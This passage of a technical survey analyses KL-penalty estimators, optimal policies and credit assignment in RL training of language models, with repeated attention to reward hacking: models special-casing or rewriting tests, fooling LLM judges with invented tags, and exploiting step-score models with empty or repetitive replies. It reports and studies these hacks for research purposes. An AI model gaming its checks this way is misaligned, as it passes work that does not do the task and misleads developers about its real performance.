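which is 90% of what the hack's own tokens get. If the hack were the longer response, the opening would get −0.0045. Under Dr. GRPO and DAPO, both responses have the same divisor and the net weight is zero, at least on fresh samples. On later steps, clipping can upset the balance again. If a shared token's ratio rises to 1.3 and the upper limit is 1.2, the clip removes the rewarded response's push and leaves the failed one's.

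The experiments on length normalization measured length, accuracy and stability, mostly in mathematics, so its effect on hack spans is a prediction. A direct test would train the same model on exploitable coding tasks with and without length normalization and compare how often short and long responses contain the hack.

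## How a per-token KL penalty acts under each formulation

Clipping limits how far a model can move within one batch, but the limit resets with the next. To limit drift over a whole training run, developers use the KL penalty, which usually compares the model with the one that training started from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the common practice of giving the reward at the end of the response and applying the penalty at each token. Because the penalty adds a reward term at every token, the whole-response and token updates no longer match exactly, even on fresh samples.

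### The chain rule

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over responses from the model in training:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A response that has become twice as likely has a log-ratio of 0.69 nats.

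Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the log-ratio of the response is the sum of the token log-ratios

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Averaging each $\ell_t$ over the next token, with the text so far held fixed, gives the divergence $D_t(s_t)$ between the two next-token distributions at that point. Hence

$$D = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ell_t\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_t(s_t)\Bigr].$$

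The KL divergence between the current and reference models over whole responses equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token, by the chain rule. The expectation is over text that the current model writes. For an agent, the tool's replies have the same probability under both models, so they cancel.

Suppose the reference model has the original probabilities of the coding example, and training has changed only the chance of a hack after a plan, from 0.6 to 0.9. The divergence at that point is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226$ nats, and it is zero everywhere else. Since 20% of responses contain a plan, $D$ is 0.045. $D_t$ is never negative, although a single log-ratio can be, as it is here when the model writes honest code after a plan.

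### Three ways to charge the same total

With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the goal is to maximize $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D$. The gradient of $D$ has two parts, because changing the parameters changes both the log-ratios and the text that the model samples. The average change in the log-ratios is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is zero. Only the change in the sampled text is left:

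$$\nabla_\theta D = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{L} \ell_k\Bigr) \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

So the penalty acts like a negative reward of $\beta \ell_k$ on each token $k$. A developer can charge it to the tokens in three ways. Take a response whose plan, hack and sign-off have log-ratios of 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2, with a reward of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1. Each part then receives the following weight, before any baseline:

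| Charge | Weight on token or part $t$ | Plan | Hack | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | $R - \beta \sum_{k} \ell_k$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Remaining sum | $R - \beta \sum_{k \ge t} \ell_k$ | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Local term | $R - \beta \ell_t$ | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The whole-response formulation naturally assigns every token the sum of the log-ratios over the full response, while the token formulation assigns each token the sum from that token onward, its return-to-go. Both give the same expected update, because the log-ratios of earlier tokens act only as a baseline. The span formulation assigns each span the sum over its own tokens and all later ones, which also gives the same expected update.

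The local term does not follow from any of the three formulations. It gives the plan 0.99 because it leaves out the 3.0 that comes later. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, describe it as one end of a scale on which later log-ratios are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per token, where $\gamma = 0$ gives the local term and $\gamma = 1$ gives the remaining sum. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that such a discount changes the objective.

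#### What the local term leaves out

The local term reduces the divergence at each point in the text as if the chance of reaching that point were fixed. In the example where training has raised only the chance of a hack after a plan, the plan has the same probability as in the reference model, so the local term doesn't penalize it. But writing a plan leads to the one place where the models differ, and the correct gradient of $D$ with respect to the plan's logit is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.226 = 0.036$.

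The local term can be too strict as well as too lenient on openings that lead to hacks. In the coding example, with $\beta = 0.5$ and the original probabilities as the reference, training with the full or remaining sum settles at a plan probability of 0.42 and an overall hack rate of 0.65, while training with the local term settles at 0.39 and 0.63. The reference model already hacks 60% of the time after a plan, so the trained model diverges from it by only 0.26 nats there, compared with 0.41 nats without a plan. The local term leaves out this difference, which makes the plan more likely under the correct penalty.

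Whether an opening gains or loses from the local term therefore depends on how much divergence follows it, compared with the alternatives.

The main argument for the local term is that it makes the gradient less noisy. Fu and colleagues derive worst-case variance bounds that grow with the fourth power of the response length for the full sum and with the square for the local term. In their toy experiment, counting more of the later log-ratios raised the variance of the gradient and made training less stable. The bounds allow for errors that all push in the same direction, so they exaggerate the usual difference, but a lot of noise can still accumulate over long chains of reasoning.

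### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can also choose where in the code to put the penalty. They can subtract it from the reward as a plain number, or they can add a formula for it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and let the software differentiate that formula. For any estimate $K$ of the divergence, computed from a sampled response, the gradient of its average is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[K] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[K\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta K\bigr].$$

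Putting $K$ in the reward gives only the first term, and putting it in the loss gives only the second. An estimate can therefore be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in open-source training libraries and the published pseudocode for GRPO.

Three estimators are in common use, known as k1, k2 and k3. They behave as follows on fresh samples:

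| Estimator | Formula per token | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\ell_t$ | Correct gradient | No penalty on average, only noise |
| k2 | $\ell_t^2 / 2$ | Wrong gradient | The local term |
| k3 | $e^{-\ell_t} - 1 + \ell_t$ | Wrong gradient | A local penalty on the opposite KL divergence |

The loss column comes from differentiating each formula. The derivative of k1 is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, which averages to zero. The derivative of k2 is that gradient times $\ell_t$, which is exactly the local term, although k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

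The derivative of k3 is $(1 - e^{-\ell_t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. Over the trained model's tokens, the term with the 1 averages to zero, and the factor $e^{-\ell_t}$ turns the average of the other term into one over the reference model's tokens. The result is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Most papers call this divergence the forward KL and $D$ the reverse KL.

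GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss. In the three-part example, that gives weights of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.98, so the penalty on the hack is 0.095 instead of the local term's 0.3. This penalty never exceeds $\beta$, however much more likely a token becomes. But a token that has become much rarer gets a very strong push upward in the few samples where it appears.

Putting k3 in the reward causes a different problem. Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 under the reference model to 0.01 under the current policy. Its log-ratio is −2.3, so k1 gives it a bonus that helps restore its probability. But k3 is never negative. Here it equals 6.7, so it penalizes the token and pushes its probability even further below the reference model's.

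### How much the wrong gradient matters in practice

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on problems from the MATH dataset. At a weight of 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient led to almost the same trade-off between reward and divergence, as expected, because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the models are close. With k1 in the loss, the model drifted further for the same reward at every weight they tried, as one would expect without a penalty.

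The differences were much larger when the models started far apart. In a second experiment, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence. With k3 in the loss, the divergence barely fell. The local term reduced it, the full sum reduced it faster, and the remaining sum reduced it fastest. This is fairly direct evidence that later log-ratios matter, because the divergence was the only objective, with no task reward to affect the comparison.

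Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions while training for reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, using RLOO on fresh samples and penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. The results matched the formulas closely:

- k1 in the loss was unstable at some weights for Qwen and at all but one for Llama.
- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every weight.
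- k3 in the loss was stable despite its wrong gradient.
- k1 in the reward was stable and gave the best final models.

At a weight of 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss for Qwen by a relative 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient. In a further run with this setup, Qwen trained stably and did better than with k3 in the loss alone. So k3 is usable, and the collapse came from using only one of the two terms.

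These gains could have causes other than penalizing early tokens for later divergence. Moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, and the same $\beta$ can restrain the policy by a different amount in each formulation. Smaller weights generally gave better scores, so a formulation that restrained the policy less at the same $\beta$ would also have scored better. In a separate test on code reasoning with Qwen3-4B, training without a penalty did best.

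Shah and colleagues found that the penalty had a clearer benefit when the samples came from an older version of the model. They trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game, using samples from a version 5, 10 or 20 updates behind the one being trained. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss.

### Does it help to charge for later tokens?

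Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, tested the remaining sum within GRPO. Their method, FRPO, computes GRPO's usual advantage from the reward and then subtracts $\beta$ times the remaining sum of log-ratios from each token's advantage. They trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The averages over their six benchmarks, in percent, are:

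| Model | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, k3 in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO was well ahead on the largest model, slightly ahead on the smallest and slightly behind on the middle one. The reported standard deviations come from resampling the answers, so they do not measure variation between training runs. FRPO also uses k1 while the comparison method uses k3, so the two methods differ in the direction of the divergence as well as in the penalty for later tokens.

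Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalization made training collapse on all three models, although Shah and colleagues found the same placement stable with RLOO. The likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses in a group pass, their adjusted rewards differ only by the penalty. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation scales those differences up to the size of ordinary advantages, and $\beta$ cancels out. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty's effect still scales with $\beta$.

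Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reach the opposite conclusion about later tokens. They argue that developers should use the local term for long reasoning, even though the full sum matches the stated objective. Their evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2% with GRPO and 10.6% with WARP, an earlier method that uses the full sum. But WARP differs from GRPO in more than its KL term, so the gap could have many causes.

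Their remaining experiments test two other changes. One replaces the fixed reference model with a moving average of the model's own past parameters, which raised the average to 34.8%. The other computes the divergence exactly over the 32 most probable tokens at each position and samples only the remainder, which raised it to 42.3% with the forward KL. Since k3 in the loss already follows the gradient of the forward KL on average, the second gain probably comes from less noise. On six mathematics benchmarks, the two changes together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 50.3% under GRPO to 52.8%.

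### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D$ has a simple form. Define a distribution that multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential factor in its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

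$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[R - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Bigr] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. DPO relies on the same relation between reward and log-ratio.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the same whether an action is a whole response, a span or a token, because the reward depends only on the finished response and, by the chain rule, the per-token penalties add up to the divergence between whole responses. A model that writes one token at a time can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, but each next-token probability depends on the value of everything that could follow. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a closely related result for a model that imitates several teachers. Combining the teachers' next-token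 probabilities and normalizing at each position does not give the best policy, because the correct formula also includes a sum over all continuations.

### How much a hack costs

Suppose the reference model hacks with probability $q$, a hack earns 1 and every other response earns 0. The probability of a hack at the optimum is

$$p^* = \frac{q\, e^{1/\beta}}{q\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}.$$

A model can also sample only hacks, in the same proportions as the reference model does. Each hack is then $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference model, so the divergence is $\log(1/q)$.

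| Reference probability of a hack | Cost of always hacking (nats) | Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.995 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.69 | 0.0007 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.02 | 0.000007 |

If the reference model writes a hack once in a hundred responses, a policy that always hacks receives a penalty of 0.46 at a KL weight of 0.1, which is less than half of the reward. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 2.3, which exceeds the reward.

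A model that fully adopts the hack diverges from the reference model by at most 4.6 nats in total, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Over 10,000 tokens, that averages less than 0.0005 nats per token, so a developer who watches only the per-token average could easily miss this change. Most of the divergence comes from the few tokens that commit the model to the hack, because the reference model also tends to continue a hack once it has begun.

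Fu and colleagues observed the same pattern with repetition. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match a teacher model, and some of the student's responses fell into loops. Once a loop had started, the teacher also gave the repeated tokens a high probability, so the comparison with the teacher hardly penalized them.

If the reference model also solves the task honestly in 10% of its responses, the optimum keeps the ratio of honest solutions to hacks at ten to one, so hacks make up only 9% of successes. But the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues showed that preserving the reference model's mix helps only if training without the penalty would have reached a worse one.

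#### The same weight in different algorithms

These optima assume the correct gradient and a reward that isn't divided by its standard deviation, but GRPO's usual form meets neither condition. Yao and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, this division changes the objective from the pass rate $p$ to $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 10 at $p = 0.01$, so the reward for a hack that rare counts about ten times as much against the same penalty.

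One can calculate where each version settles if a single token decides whether the response hacks, the reference probability is 0.01, the groups are large and the samples are fresh:

| Update | Hack probability, $\beta = 0.1$ | Hack probability, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient, reward not divided | 0.995 | 0.07 |
| k3 in the loss, reward not divided | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Correct gradient, reward divided | Approaches 1 | 0.38 |
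| k3 in the loss, reward divided (GRPO) | 0.99 | 0.80 |

At a weight of 0.5, the stated objective would hold the hack at 7%, while GRPO's usual update lets it reach 80%. The estimator and the normalization account for all of the difference. Whether the action is a whole response or a single token doesn't affect any of these numbers.

The k3 rows also depend on rare samples. When the model hacks 90% of the time, most of the restraint comes from a strong upward push on the probability of the one response in ten that does not hack. A group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no such response.

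#### Moving the reference model

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate that the optimum after $i$ such rounds is the same as the optimum after one round with weight $\beta/i$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ therefore lead to the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, and the hack in the example goes from 7% to 99.5%. A moving-average reference like Zhang and Ba's should also loosen the penalty over time, because it gradually moves toward the current model.

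Yet resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries of Reddit posts from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a separate, stronger reward model. Lowering $\beta$ alone did not have the same effect. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter optima, regions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward and where the training reward model was more accurate. If they are right, the formula for the optimum leaves out something important about how training reaches it.

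### Does the penalty restrain hacks in experiments?

The penalty is computed without information about which responses are hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) formalizes this for automatic checkers that accept all correct responses and some wrong ones. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" among the accepted responses would not change the rewards, the reference model or the penalty, so every update would be the same. No method that uses only this information can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct responses.

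Moya and colleagues also prove that the penalty limits how far the hack rate can move from the reference model's. If training starts at the reference model with pass rate $p_0$ and uses penalty weight $\beta$, the KL divergence is at most $(1 - p_0)/\beta$, and the hack rate can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. At ordinary weights, this bound rules out almost nothing. With $p_0 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it allows a change of 0.995, while the true change at the optimum is 0.06. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 requires a weight of about 50.

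Experiments give mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K word problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed check of the answer and its format. The other used a small language model as the judge, which the trained models learned to fool with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. They compared the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes large policy gradients to steer training toward flatter optima. True accuracy, in percent, was:

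| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty kept the larger model from collapsing completely into reward hacking. It made little difference to the smaller model with the judge and lowered its score by eight points with the fixed check.

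*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no such benefit. Llama-3.1-8B was trained against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The paper notes that this agrees with 2023 work by Gao and colleagues, in which a KL penalty did not measurably improve performance on the true objective.

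The formula for the optimum suggests one way to reconcile these results. Strings of brackets and invented tags are probably very rare in the reference model's responses, so adopting them adds many nats of KL divergence. If the exploits in the Llama experiment were closer to ordinary writing, the penalty for adopting them would have been small at the weights tested. The two studies also differ in models, judges and reward scales, so this is only a hypothesis. A developer could test it by sampling several thousand responses from the reference model before training and counting how many contain the exploit. The negative logarithm of that frequency gives the divergence from adopting the exploit. If no sample contains it, the number of samples still gives a rough lower limit on the divergence.

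## Whether finer credit curbs reward hacking or speeds it up

The KL penalty applies to hacks and honest solutions alike. Credit assignment locates the part of a response that earned the reward, so it seems more selective, but that part is the hack when the reward is flawed.

### Accurate credit under a flawed reward

The argument that finer credit won't stop reward hacking goes as follows:

1. The measured reward is higher for a hack than for the honest attempts the model can currently produce.
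2. Accurate credit for a span is its effect on the expected measured reward.
3. The hack span therefore gets a large positive advantage, and incidental spans get none.
4. Training on these advantages reinforces the hack, with less noise than broadcasting would produce.

The definition of credit doesn't refer to the task the developer intended. In the coding example, exact credit goes to the hack and not to the sign-off.

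*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, includes a small example in which the values are known exactly. The agent is supposed to avoid pits, but an edit to the reward gives it 20 points for falling into one. Any pit reward above 7.774 makes the nearest pit the best destination, so the exact solution is to go there, and the trained agent did so in all ten runs. With a pit reward of 5, the trained agent also sought pits, but because it had learned poorly. Better value estimates would have fixed the behavior at 5 points but not at 20.

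On fresh samples, exact credit gives the hack the same expected update as broadcasting, so any speedup must come from lower noise. Suppose the coding response also contains 500 incidental yes-or-no choices, each with probability 0.5. With a baseline of 0.2, broadcasting adds a variance of 0.04 per choice, or 20 in total, all of which exact credit removes. The example's original five logits contribute only 0.115.

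If every choice had its own parameters, noise from incidental text would not affect the hack, which would spread equally fast under coarse or fine credit. In a real model, choices share parameters, so this noise also disturbs the hack's probability. Many developers also scale down any update whose overall size exceeds a limit, so noise from hundreds of incidental tokens shrinks the part of the update that reinforces the hack. Under these conditions, more accurate credit should let a model learn the hack from fewer samples.

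### Faster learning of whatever the check rewards

Some credit methods give relevant tokens more weight, which changes the expected update as well as the noise. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced one such method, MRTPO, for training with several automatic checks at once. For example, a tool-using model may get one reward for the format of its output and another for calling the right tool.

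To find the tokens relevant to a reward, the model reads its own response twice, once with the information that the check uses and once without it. The relevance $q_{k,t}$ of position $t$ to reward $k$ is the distance between the two next-token distributions at that position. MRTPO then multiplies the advantage from reward $k$ by

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance over the response and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights average 1, so each response keeps the same total advantage. In one tool-calling model, the tags that the format check reads had about three times the average relevance, which gives them twice the uniform advantage.

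The comparison method, GDPO, computes the same advantages but applies them equally to every token in a response. After ten training steps on tool calling, a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO. These figures exaggerate the difference, because by step ten MRTPO's score had already risen steeply and the other two had not yet done so. The median number of steps to reach a format reward of 0.8 was 13 for MRTPO, 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO, and MRTPO and GDPO ended with similar accuracy. On a database-query task, MRTPO raised average accuracy from GDPO's 71.6% to 73.2%. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the placement of the weights mattered.

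None of the checks in these experiments was deliberately flawed, but the method reinforces whatever the check rewards, whether or not the check is a good one. If the format check accepted empty reasoning tags, MRTPO would presumably teach a model to write empty tags about as quickly as filled ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that more efficient optimization also makes misspecified rewards easier to optimize.

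### When step rewards are added up

Finer credit often comes from finer rewards, which can have flaws that the original reward did not. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training language models on such scores. They fine-tuned a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and used it to train three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 problems.

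The usual return-to-go for a step is the sum of its own score and all later scores. In one example from training, the response had three thinking steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Before any baseline was subtracted, the thinking steps got returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the solution steps got between −0.17 and −1.24. Training on these returns taught the model to think about the problem without solving it.

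The credit was accurate for its objective. The return from the fourth step onward was −0.17, so the response would have scored higher if it had stopped after the thinking. The flaw was in summing the step scores, which can reward a response for having many high-scoring steps even if it never reaches an answer.

Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with the minimum. Their method, PURE, finds the lowest-scoring step $w$ in a response and uses the return

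$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w,\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $n$ is the number of steps. The code uses a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores. In the same example, every step now got a negative return, the lowest being −0.32 at the first wrong step. Adding more good steps no longer helps, because the worst step sets the score.

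#### Results with the minimum

With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% the model started with. Adding an answer check for a tenth of the problems did not prevent this collapse. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the accuracy of training on an answer check alone in about 30% of the steps. The average accuracies of the best saved versions, in percent, were:

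| Base model | Before training | Answer check only | Step scores only (minimum) | Step scores plus answer check on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Nearly all of the 53.3's lead comes from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems. Without it, the three methods in that row are within a point of each other.

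These results do not show that finer credit curbs hacking, because PURE changed the objective. They also don't show that using the minimum step score requires step-level credit. A useful control would take the lowest step score and apply that one reward across the whole response. PURE's credit rule only approximates the minimum. Suppose the first step scores 0.5. A second step that scores 0.9 gets a return of 0, but one that scores 0.2 becomes the new minimum and gets 0.2, so training favors the worse step.

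#### What still went wrong

Using the minimum only delayed reward hacking. At training step 270, the step scores rose while the rate of correct answers dropped sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step scores alone. The models had begun to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The PRM, which evaluates a step without information about whether anything follows it, gave these replies high scores.

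Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step also favors short responses. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a nine-step solution has a 39% chance of avoiding one, while a one-step reply has a 90% chance. Cheng and colleagues saw models put everything into one very long step, though they traced this to a baseline that penalized responses with more steps.

Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiments. In a further run with the step scores doubled, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. The model had started to produce long, repetitive responses, and training broke down within five updates. The whole-response check was also at fault in this run, because it accepted those responses as correct.

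#### Step scores elsewhere

Models find similar exploits in other tasks with step rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps known to earn it. The paper subtracts 0.3 from the reward of responses that loop without reaching the answer.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a Qwen3.5-9B agent to edit film trailers. One language model scored each turn, and another helped score the finished edit. When the turn scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising while the agent reasoned at excessive length, made redundant tool calls and completed fewer tasks. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50 avoided most of the damage. The average task score was then 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on the finished edit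 alone and 0.284 before training.

Most of that gain came from the longest task, which took more than 60 turns on average. On that task, training on the finished edit alone reached 0.201, compared with 0.239 for fixed turn scores and 0.293 for fading turn scores. Step scores can therefore help early in training, when a single final reward provides little guidance, and become harmful once the model has learned to exploit them.

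### Can the credit model itself be hacked?

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, argue more generally that GRPO owes much of its success to a simple reward that depends on few outside sources and is therefore robust against hacking. If a method gets finer credit from an auxiliary model, such as a reward model or PPO's critic, the policy can exploit that model's errors.

Whether finer credit curbs reward hacking or speeds it up depends on how the method uses the auxiliary model. If the model's scores add to the reward, as in PURE, the policy can gain by raising them. If they only act as a baseline, as RED's partial scores do with the plain policy gradient, the policy gains nothing from their errors. PPO's critic falls in between, because its errors can bias the update but it keeps training on the actual rewards. If the policy moves toward text that the critic overrates, the critic gets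 more examples of that text and its estimates can be corrected, whereas a fixed PRM's scores stay the same.

CAPO itself adds an auxiliary score. A general-purpose language model reads each solution and lists the wrong steps, and a token's reward is

$$R_t = 2 r_v - \mathbb{1}[t \text{ is in a wrong step}],$$

where $r_v$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The factor of 2 ensures that a token in a wrong step of a correct solution still gets more than any token in an incorrect one. Xie and colleagues found that when the penalty was too large, responses grew longer and the average token reward rose, but accuracy fell. The models were padding their solutions with simple, correct steps. Judging each step only by its correctness therefore did not make the credit immune to exploitation.

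Whole-response rewards can also lead to hacking. Xie and colleagues note that reward models, which usually score whole responses, often have this problem. Automatic checks can have it too, even without an auxiliary model. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, and deliberately let the models rewrite the tests. When evaluated with the same access, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%.

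The models learned the hack on their second attempt. In the first ten or so steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new versions too. They then turned to honest solutions, which rarely passed, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to hacking sooner. Broadcasting was evidently precise enough to teach the hack, and how much reward honest work could earn determined the timing.

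### Penalizing a detected hack

The discussion so far assumes that the reward for the hack is left in place. If a developer can detect and penalize hacks, accurate credit seems to help curb them. It can direct the penalty at the part of the response that contains the hack, while a whole-response penalty also falls on any sound work in the same response.

The coding example shows that this is only partly right. Suppose a detected hack costs 2 points, so the net reward for a hacked response falls from 1 to −1. The developer could apply the penalty in three ways:

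| Treatment of a hacked response | Weight on plan, hack, sign-off | Expected gradient, plan | Expected gradient, hack after a plan | Expected gradient, sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the whole response | −1, −1, −1 | −0.080 | −0.048 | 0 |
| Penalty on the hack span only | 1, −1, 1 | +0.080 | −0.048 | 0 |
| Penalty on the hack span, no reward for the rest | 0, −1, 0 | 0 | −0.048 | 0 |

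The whole-response penalty, like the original reward, adds only noise to the training signal for the sign-off and for any sound work that doesn't affect whether the model hacks. In a small batch, that noise might discourage a well-written helper function that happened to appear in a hacked response.

The three treatments differ on average only in how they affect text that comes before the hack and makes it more likely, such as a plan to hack. The whole-response penalty suppresses the plan. A penalty on the hack span alone leaves the plan with its share of the original reward, so training reinforces planning a hack while it suppresses carrying one out. This reinforcement weakens as hacks become rare, but until then, each extra plan creates another opportunity for a hack.

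The same mechanism can discourage honest work. Reading the test file is often sensible, but if it makes special-casing the tests more likely, a penalty on the whole response discourages it. Exact token-level credit for the penalized reward would too, but a penalty on only the tokens that carry out the hack would not. Reading the file and planning to special-case the tests can have identical effects on the reward, so a developer who wants to discourage only the planning needs labels that distinguish the two.

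*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models that answer questions about images. It concentrates positive credit on the tokens that depend most on the image and the question, but applies the full penalty to every token of a bad response. If the weights depend on which token the model drew, training could gradually make stock phrases rarer even when they do no harm, because they gain little credit in good responses and receive the full penalty in bad ones.

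### Discounting whole responses

Wu and Tang's remedy for the test rewriting, Advantage Modification, works on whole responses. To build a detector, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the speaker pursues a shortcut, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity over 60 such pairs. The shortcut score of a response measures how far its internal activity points in this direction. Let $z$ be the score relative to the other responses to the same prompt. In the more effective of two versions, a response with $z > 0$ has its reward multiplied by

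$$1 - \alpha\, \sigma(z).$$

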